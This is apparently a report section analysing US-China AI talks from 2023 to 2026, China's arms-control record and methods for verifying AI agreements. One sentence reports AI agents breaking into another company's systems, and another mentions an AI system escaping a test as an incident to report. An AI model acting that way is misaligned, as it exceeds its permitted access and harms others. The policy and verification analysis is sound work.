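The organisers of IDAIS point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries met during the Cold War. The first took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Canada, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons threatened human survival. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it, and the 22 scientists who attended included Americans, Soviets and one from China. They came as individuals and talked in private. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders. Admirers credit them with helping to bring about treaties on nuclear tests, missile defence and biological weapons.

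The political scientist Matthew Evangelista examined these claims in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) and found that scientists had real but limited influence. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December, but the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. American scientists also spent years arguing to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier rejected that argument in 1967, but the two governments agreed to limit such defences in 1972. Cost and technical problems also gave both sides reasons to limit them.

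The 1962 proposal gave leaders who already wanted a test ban a possible solution to a specific technical problem. The Venice call for verification research is the closest parallel in AI, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet said it wants a limit that would need verifying. Pugwash also depended on governments letting their scientists attend. Chinese scientists stopped coming after 1960, as China's relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and did not return until the 1980s.

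## What the two governments have agreed and refused, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, American and Chinese officials jointly declared that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government accepted a limit on developing frontier AI. There is no public record of either government offering the other such a limit, so it is hard to say that China has refused one.

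### From Bletchley to Geneva

The first joint text on frontier AI was the Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed at Britain's AI summit on 1 November 2023. The signatories warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or problems of control. They promised to keep meeting and to support shared research, and they left each country to choose its own rules. The next day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

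Fifteen months later, at the Paris summit, China signed the closing statement, but this time the United States refused. The statement was a general declaration, mostly about making AI open and inclusive, so the United States was not rejecting a safety limit.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. China's own list of participants also included people from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, so the Chinese side may have had more expertise than it chose to use.

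The two governments' accounts of the day in Geneva have little in common. The White House said its officials had raised China's misuse of AI. China's foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing it. Neither side announced a result or a date for another meeting, and there was no second round while Biden was president. American officials had said beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation. The talks were a poor test of what either side would accept, because the Chinese delegation complained about export controls to people who had no authority to change them, and the Americans asked about safety without offering anything in return.

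### The nuclear statement of 2024

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment in nearly the same words, along with a looser promise to be prudent about military AI. The nuclear commitment is the most substantial one on AI that the two countries have confirmed together.

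The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to react might do little more than approve. The leaders did not agree on any way to verify compliance, and it is hard to see how they could have, since neither military would show the other how it commands its nuclear weapons.

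Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse a broader document on military AI at an international summit in Seoul. The Seoul document also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but extended this to the steps that inform a decision to use them. Beijing may have disliked the wider scope, or preferred to make such a promise directly to an American president rather than join a text that other countries had drafted.

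Each government had its own reasons for the policy, so the promise is easy to believe. That also makes Lima a weak precedent for a restraint agreement, which would require both governments to give up something they want.

### How Mythos restarted the talks

The two governments held no formal AI dialogue in the first year of Trump's second term. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems. The group eventually included 150 organisations in 15 countries, but no Chinese ones. Dario Amodei also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

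Trump met Xi in Beijing five weeks after the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had discussed "guardrails" for AI, according to The New Arab's *Trump says made 'fantastic trade deals' with Xi*. He also said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Trump confirmed on his flight home that guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips had both been on the agenda, according to The Next Web, which also reported that no signed text had followed.

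Mythos, an American model, probably changed the American position more than the Chinese one. Chinese officials had been calling for international talks on AI governance since 2023, whereas Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that he was not there to discuss AI safety. By May 2026, Mythos had shown what terrorists or criminals might soon be able to do, and Bessent was proposing joint work to stop them, which would not require either state to hold back its own labs.

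The timing gives some support to McGuire's claim that an American lead gets Beijing to negotiate. But the summit covered trade and Iran as well as AI, and Trump would have met Xi anyway. The American lead also did not make it simple to cooperate on the danger. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, the US government restricted foreign access to both models. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. This left officials in Beijing who wanted to protect Chinese networks without the best means of studying a threat they had been told about.

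By July, the two sides were planning their first AI session. Asia Times reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were set to top the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington in September. The second is a commercial complaint, much as export controls had been China's complaint in Geneva. Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the advantage, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened.

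### The Washington agreement of September 2026

The session took place in New York the weekend before the summit, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the discussion, according to a commerce ministry account reported in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", a description that excludes the earlier talks in Geneva.

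The advantage of putting the two chief trade negotiators in charge is that both report to their presidents, have the authority to make a deal, and already meet regularly. But it also means AI safety is negotiated alongside tariffs and chips, which MacCarthy and Schonander had warned against. They had also worried that Chinese politicians would outrank American experts, after a rumour that Beijing would send Cai Qi, one of the Party's seven most senior officials. In the end, neither side chose a technical specialist to lead.

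Expectations for the summit were low, mostly because of Trump. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reproduces the post. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump also described the Justice Department as the main guardrail on AI. At the White House that day, Xi asked for AI to stay under human control. This doesn't contradict Trump's account of China's position, since Xi could want safeguards and still oppose a slowdown. However, the only evidence that Xi also wanted to leave AI where it is comes from Trump.

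Each government published its own list of results on 26 September. The American list is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Berkowitz (2026) summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI is seventh of eight items.

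| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Nothing |

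"Super intelligence" in the American text is the administration's word for AI in general. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all government documents. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry said it respected the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but kept writing "AI". The disagreement shows how quickly two governments can publish different accounts of what they have just agreed, even when nothing is at stake.

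The incident channel, which both governments confirmed, is the most practical result. As Berkowitz points out, they did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, and those details will determine whether it is of any use. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and a Chinese official might reasonably want to hear about an attack like that while it was still going on. An American official would want to know if someone had stolen a powerful model from a Chinese lab. In both cases, the government making the call would be admitting an embarrassing failure to its main rival, and a promise to set up a channel does not oblige either government to call.

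Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", though the Chinese text does not connect this with AI. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also found no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

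### Chips, then Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He hoped this would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But he said that neither side should have illusions about their differences, and that their interests would not always coincide. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump explained his reluctance about new guardrails by saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent's plan looks much like the parallel approach that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend.

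Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing did not cancel the meeting, though it could easily have taken the rule as an insult. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had never done for a foreign leader.

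The meeting is further evidence that export controls do not stop Chinese leaders from talking. We can infer little from it about whether pressure makes China more willing to accept limits, because Xi had other reasons to be friendly. He was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and a trade truce was due to expire in January.

The leaders talked for about an hour, and three accounts of what they said about AI have emerged. They do not match.

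The first account is China's official one, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI, and should make sure that AI always remains under human control. The account uses "artificial intelligence" in Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" in Trump's, which list it after farm products and energy as a field for cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, which Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions too. The Chinese-language account doesn't mention guardrails or military AI.

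The second is Trump's. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC he and Xi were both strongly interested in the subject and thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, so the phrase might refer to the incident channel, to testing, or to nothing in particular. On the same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow it.

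Bessent gave the third and most specific account on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. If China confirms the understanding, it will extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to conventional war. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since it would cover an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets drawn up by a machine. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

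China's silence about military AI might mean that Bessent exaggerated a passing remark, or that Beijing agreed in principle and wanted to settle the wording first. No Chinese official has confirmed the reported agreement, so the only account of it is American, whereas both governments published the Lima statement.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about them, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng were both in the city for the summit, and Xinhua lists He Lifeng and Cai Qi among the officials at the leaders' meeting. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks on his return describes a separate session on AI. The two men may have met without announcing it, or the governments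 may have treated the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The governments may also have let the date pass, which would mean they missed the only deadline in the September agreement.

After the trip, Bessent again described the limits of cooperation. He said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy, and that the new rule had reduced Chinese companies' access to chips abroad.

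### What the record shows about consent

China has accepted talks, a warning channel and human control of nuclear weapons, all of which require it to give up little, and it has not publicly demanded an end to export controls in return. This is some evidence against the view that Beijing rejects any AI agreement with the United States on principle. McGuire's narrower prediction, that Chinese officials would use a safety dialogue to seek American technology, has been neither confirmed nor refuted. They raised export controls in Geneva and had an easy opportunity to do so again at the New York session, but no transcript is public.

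None of this shows whether China would accept a limit on its best models. The Chinese government would have agreed to everything on this list whether it was ready to accept such a limit or determined to refuse one. While Trump says he wants to leave things exactly where they are, Xi can call for human control of AI without anyone asking him to turn the phrase into a rule.

The evidence of unwillingness is clearer on the American side. Trump has said publicly that he does not want guardrails that would hold the technology back, and his Treasury secretary describes the American lead as a form of defence. The administration's interest in talks after Mythos shows that a president can change his mind, and officials could have made private offers that would alter this assessment. On the public record, though, the US government has not asked China whether it would sign a treaty, so Americans who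 reject one because China would never sign are relying on a prediction.

Washington could learn more about China's intentions without a treaty. It could propose a list of incidents that each government must report within a day, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI system breaking out of a test. It could also offer to delay releasing an American model with a particular hacking ability if China did the same. China's answer to either proposal would reveal more than another statement about human control. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December 2026.

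## Earlier cases: misjudged rivals and China's record in agreements

Because there is no AI limit to judge China by, the evidence has to come from other fields. Governments have badly overestimated their rivals' weapons in some cases and badly underestimated them in others. Over about forty years, China has kept some agreements, broken others and refused to sign still others. McGuire calls China's arms control record poor, and the evidence supports him on some promises but not on others.

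### The German bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The evidence was thin but worrying. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Fear of a German bomb helped launch the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

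The German army had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German project stayed small. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the project had achieved. Preparing for a German bomb was a reasonable precaution given what American leaders knew at the start, but the Manhattan Project continued after its original reason, the German threat, had disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, later a founder of the Pugwash conferences, is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. A country that starts a crash programme out of fear may not stop when it learns that its rival isn't racing.

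The overestimate behind the "missile gap" was less excusable. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and two months later it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Khrushchev then boasted that his factories were mass-producing intercontinental missiles. In the winter of 1959–60, the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 of them on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the number to between 10 and 25.

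American agencies had so little evidence that their beliefs about Soviet aims largely determined their forecasts. Most members of the board thought that Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to deter an attack or to strike first in a crisis, and expected 350 to 450 missiles on launchers by mid-1963. The head of Air Force intelligence thought they wanted "decisive military superiority", and expected 640. The 1961 revision reduced the mid-1963 forecast to 75 to 125 launchers.

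Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, conclude that the missile gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably from 1959. They note that the most exaggerated estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile threat. Satellites settled the question, and the first successful one, in August 1960, took more usable photographs than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union. A Soviet colonel spying for the West also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

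By then, the United States had started or sped up about a dozen weapons programmes in response to the Soviet launches. President Eisenhower had also stopped U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for arms control talks and the flights angered Moscow. The same conflict between diplomacy and spying could arise again if Washington wanted both an AI deal and better intelligence on Chinese data centres.

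### Team B

In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess the evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. The Soviet Union was then fitting its missiles with several warheads each. Team B concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American missiles in a first strike. Government analysts soon reached much the same conclusion in official estimates, writing that the Soviet Union aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

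A first strike on missile silos needs very accurate warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares American estimates of Soviet accuracy with Soviet records. Before Team B, the American agencies thought that half the warheads from the first of the new missiles would land within about 470 metres of their targets. Afterwards they cut the figure to 400 metres. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the original estimate already overstated the missiles' accuracy and the revision increased the error. Podvig calculated that it took until 1991 for Soviet missiles to barely reach the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had credited them with a decade earlier.

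The records also describe an internal Soviet dispute around 1970, which ended with a decision to build missiles that could survive an attack and be fired in retaliation. This fits poorly with Team B's account of Soviet aims, though it doesn't rule out that some generals hoped for more than the ability to retaliate. Greater accuracy was a main goal of the next round of Soviet improvements. In the United States, fear of a "window of vulnerability" opened the way for the MX and Trident II missiles and, later, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

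Team B still has defenders. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), a collection from an American defence institute, credits Team B with warning the CIA against mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. Team B was wrong about the missiles, but this warning was sound, because American officials were making that mistake about germ weapons.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. Three years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft had provided for inspections, but the Americans and Soviets took them out.

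Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to 40 or 50 research and production facilities, many of them in civilian ministries or a nominally civilian organisation. If a major war had seemed likely, its reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year.

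Western governments had grounds for suspicion. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But the West did not grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until October 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain. Over the next two years, Western leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme as many as fifteen times. He denied that it existed, though Politburo papers show that he knew about it. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to close it down, but left the officers who had run it in their jobs.

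For almost twenty years, the West observed a ban that the Soviet Union was breaking, with little idea what it might have to defend against. Soviet motives are still uncertain. Zilinskas (2016) warns in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that most of the evidence comes from civilian scientists who were never told how the leadership reached its decisions. He thinks biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering helped persuade the military to support the program.

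Soviet leaders may also have misjudged the Americans. Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Bangor Daily News (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their joint history, thought false beliefs about American work might have led Moscow to produce more anthrax. Leitenberg later concluded that the deception did not cause the decision to break the convention, but false beliefs could still have increased production.

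The same government kept its promises under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, over twice as many as the United States, while American inspectors checked. The biological weapons treaty, by contrast, had no inspections. One case of cheating is therefore a poor guide to whether a government will cheat under different terms.

### What China has signed

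China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The nuclear treaty suited China well because it recognises only five nuclear powers, and China is one of them. China could therefore keep its bombs as long as it did not help others to get them.

China did not fully keep this promise at first. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium. In 2000, Beijing also promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. According to a report for the US Congress, described by The Washington Times (2026), the Chinese government no longer takes a direct part in nuclear proliferation or transfers complete missile systems. But Chinese companies still sell missile-related goods to countries including Iran and North Korea, and American officials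 blame weak Chinese export controls. After 25 years of American complaints, it is hard to believe that Beijing could not have done more to stop these sales.

The record on chemical and biological weapons is harder to judge. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) lists the four countries that Washington said had failed to uphold the chemical treaty, and China is not among them. In the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the only section on China comes under the biological treaty. In earlier editions, the department questioned whether China had ever dismantled the biological weapons programme that Washington believes it had before joining that treaty. The department uses "violation" for a breach it has established and "concern" where the facts or the law remain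 uncertain, and it keeps some of its findings secret. The Soviet case shows why a lack of proof offers little reassurance under a treaty without inspections.

In 1996, China and the United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it. The treaty is not in force, though both countries say they have stopped testing. In February 2026, an American official said that China had secretly set off an underground nuclear explosion in 2020, citing a signal from a seismic station in Kazakhstan. Some experts had questioned whether the explosion happened, according to The Washington Times (2026). In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) reports that American scientists have since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect muffled tests, which suggests that they cannot yet identify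 every small test.

### What China has refused

China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has long argued that its force is too far behind the American and Russian ones for it to join talks on limits, as The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) notes. Outside experts estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile. China's arsenal is growing fast, so the argument becomes less convincing every year, but a treaty that froze all three arsenals today would still leave China far behind.

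American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement that depended on regular meetings could break down in the same way, over a dispute unrelated to AI. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026) includes a Chinese complaint that Washington never took China's concerns seriously.

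Beijing's position may be softening. On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts to their arsenals. Trump said that morning that China would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, but nobody else has confirmed this. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had also been pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. If China agreed, that would be the best evidence yet that Beijing might one day let foreigners check its AI.

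Refusing to sign an agreement is different from breaking one. If China planned to cheat on whatever it signed, it could have accepted nuclear limits long ago and been praised for it. Its refusals suggest that it expects signing an agreement to constrain it.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms, or knowingly support anyone who did. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying on governments. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking the year before and was preparing sanctions.

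At first the promise seemed to work. The security company FireEye counted about 60 break-ins a month by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 a month by spring 2016. But the drop had begun in 2014, before the promise, and FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, so some of the hackers may have become better at hiding. By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were openly saying that China had broken its word.

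McGuire could use this case to argue that China complies when it fears punishment. The case also shows a weakness in his plan, because China kept the promise it made under threat of sanctions for only a few years. Once the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods anyway, Beijing had less to gain from keeping it.

### CFC-11: how air samples exposed a breach

The best-measured breach of an agreement in China involved CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once common in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that China joined in 1991, all countries had to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster and faster as leaks from old foam and refrigerators dwindled, but from about 2013 the decline slowed.

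NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains how scientists found the source:

1. Thirteen remote stations around the world measured how much CFC-11 was in the air. Because scientists know roughly how quickly the gas breaks down, they could calculate how much somebody must be adding.
2. Two stations in South Korea and Japan recorded spikes when polluted air blew past. Computer models of the wind traced the spikes back to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei.
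3. The same air carried extra carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside it. That pointed to new production, since leaks from old foam would not explain the carbon tetrachloride.

The table gives emissions in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
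| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Emissions from eastern China roughly doubled, which accounts for about half of the global rise. They then fell by about 10,000 tonnes a year, which is about 60 percent of the global fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, because monitoring stations cover only part of the world.

Scientists announced the global rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China in 2019. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits these studies and other investigations with prompting a Chinese government crackdown. That is probably right but may not be the whole explanation. Judging by the related chemicals, production seems to have begun falling in 2017 or 2018, so some factories may have stopped before the first announcement. Beijing was also already sending inspectors to the provinces to deal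 with other kinds of air pollution.

There is no public evidence that the Chinese government ordered or wanted the CFC-11 production. The likely culprits were companies saving money in provinces whose officials had also under-reported air pollution. A lab or a local government could likewise break an AI agreement without the national government ordering or wanting it. The government did act on CFC-11, and emissions fell, but new foam in eastern China still held about 75,000 tonnes of the gas in 2019 and will leak it for years.

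### Is the record poor?

McGuire says China's "track record of abiding by arms control commitments it does make is poor", but he does not name one it has broken. The table sorts the cases by three features that might explain China's behaviour. The judgements about China's interests are rough.

| Commitment | Same limits for everyone? | Could others detect a breach? | Did compliance suit Beijing? | Record |
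|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, China may keep its bombs | Often, through intelligence | Mostly | State help for other countries' programmes stopped after early breaches |
| Promise on missile exports | No, it bound only China | Often | Less, since sales brought money and influence | Poor |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Yes | Fairly well, with inspections | Yes | No proven breach |
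| Biological weapons treaty | Yes | Poorly | Unclear | Unresolved American concerns |
| Halt to nuclear tests | Yes | Large tests yes, small ones not always | Partly | One disputed allegation |
| Promise on commercial hacking | Yes, but China had more to give up | Partly | Only while sanctions threatened | Kept for a time, then broken, according to Washington |
| Ban on CFC-11 | Yes by 2010, after a longer deadline for developing countries | Yes, but only after years | Yes for the state, no for some companies | Companies broke it, then emissions fell |

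Calling China's record "poor" is fair for missile exports and, in the end, for commercial hacking, but too harsh for the record as a whole. China's conduct has been worst where compliance meant losing money or influence and the penalties were mild. Detection alone did not stop the missile sales. The United States repeatedly caught Chinese companies, but sanctions on a few small exporters were not enough to change Beijing's policy.

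Equal limits seem to affect whether China signs an agreement more than whether it complies. It has joined treaties that treat it as well as other countries or better, and refused nuclear limits that would keep it behind. This record supports Salib's prediction that Beijing would refuse permanent second place in AI. It also suggests that China would be most likely to keep an AI agreement if its leaders themselves feared losing control of AI or expected punishment harsher than sanctions on a few companies.

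Seven commitments are too few to prove any of this. Once China has kept a promise, it is easy to find an interest that seems to explain why. The table omits undiscovered breaches, and most of the accusations come from the American government, which has its own reasons to make them. The misjudged rivals are an even more selective group, since historians remember these cases for how badly somebody was wrong. They show that confident governments can err in either direction, but not which error is more common.

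AI also differs from all these cases. China gave up very little by stopping CFC-11 production, but stopping work on frontier AI might mean giving up a technology that its leaders expect to transform the economy and the army. Copies of a model are also much easier to hide than a missile. The time available to respond may be far shorter too. About five years passed between the start of the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the first public announcement of it, and the ozone layer could survive the delay. AI may change too much in five years to allow a similar delay, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT five years before December 2026.

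## Whether verification can replace trust

If the United States could catch Chinese cheating in time to respond, it could sign an agreement even if it expected China to cheat whenever it could get away with it. In the assurance game described earlier, an 80 percent chance of timely detection lowered the confidence a government needs in its rival from 1/2 to 1/6. Within a few years, inspectors with access to data centres and chip factories could probably catch large-scale cheating. Small hidden projects are much harder to find, and they will matter more as AI needs less compute.

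Better verification does not make either government willing to sign an agreement. A government that would accept a limit on AI might still refuse inspectors. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) expect a country's tolerance of intrusive checks to depend partly on how much it distrusts the other side and how much it worries about AI. Distrust therefore increases the need for inspections but also makes governments less willing to accept them.

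### What inspectors could check

Satellites and spies can reveal a lot about a rival's data centres without its permission. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, that reliably finding out what the computers are doing requires the owner's cooperation. Most verification proposals focus on chips because inspectors can count them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have enough compute for frontier AI.

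The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work. The table combines them with methods for finding chips and buildings.

| Method | What it measures | Cheating it could catch | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking and on-site inspection | Where chips go, and how many each site has | Smuggling and undeclared chips | Inspectors could start now | Customers, and the size and layout of sites |
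| Satellites and power records | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | Large undeclared data centres | In use, but power records need the utility's help | Locations |
| Security features in chips | Traces of what each chip has run | Forbidden work at declared sites | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Models and code, if the security fails |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or out of a site | Forbidden work at declared sites | Months to years away | Very little, if the design works |
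| Power meters and other sensors | Total computing done, for comparison with declared work | Undeclared work at declared sites | Needs more research | Some details of the work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Any kind, including secret sites | Could start now | Whatever staff reveal |
| National intelligence | Messages, spending, hiring | Any kind, including secret sites | In use | Whatever spies can reach |

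One difficult task is to prove what a data centre has computed without showing a rival the model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would be part of the following process:

1. Taps on every cable in and out of the data centre turn the passing data into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it.
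2. The foreign auditor receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data, and can watch the auditor's line to make sure that nothing else leaves.
3. Later, the auditor picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them. The owner can't substitute other data, because the hashes would not match.
4. A secure computer reruns the work and tells the auditor only whether it matches the owner's declaration and obeys the rules.

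The device covers the first two steps, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It does not require a chip that both governments trust. If guards had ruled out hidden cables and transmitters, the device would make it hard to get out the results of a forbidden job, though it would not stop the job from running.

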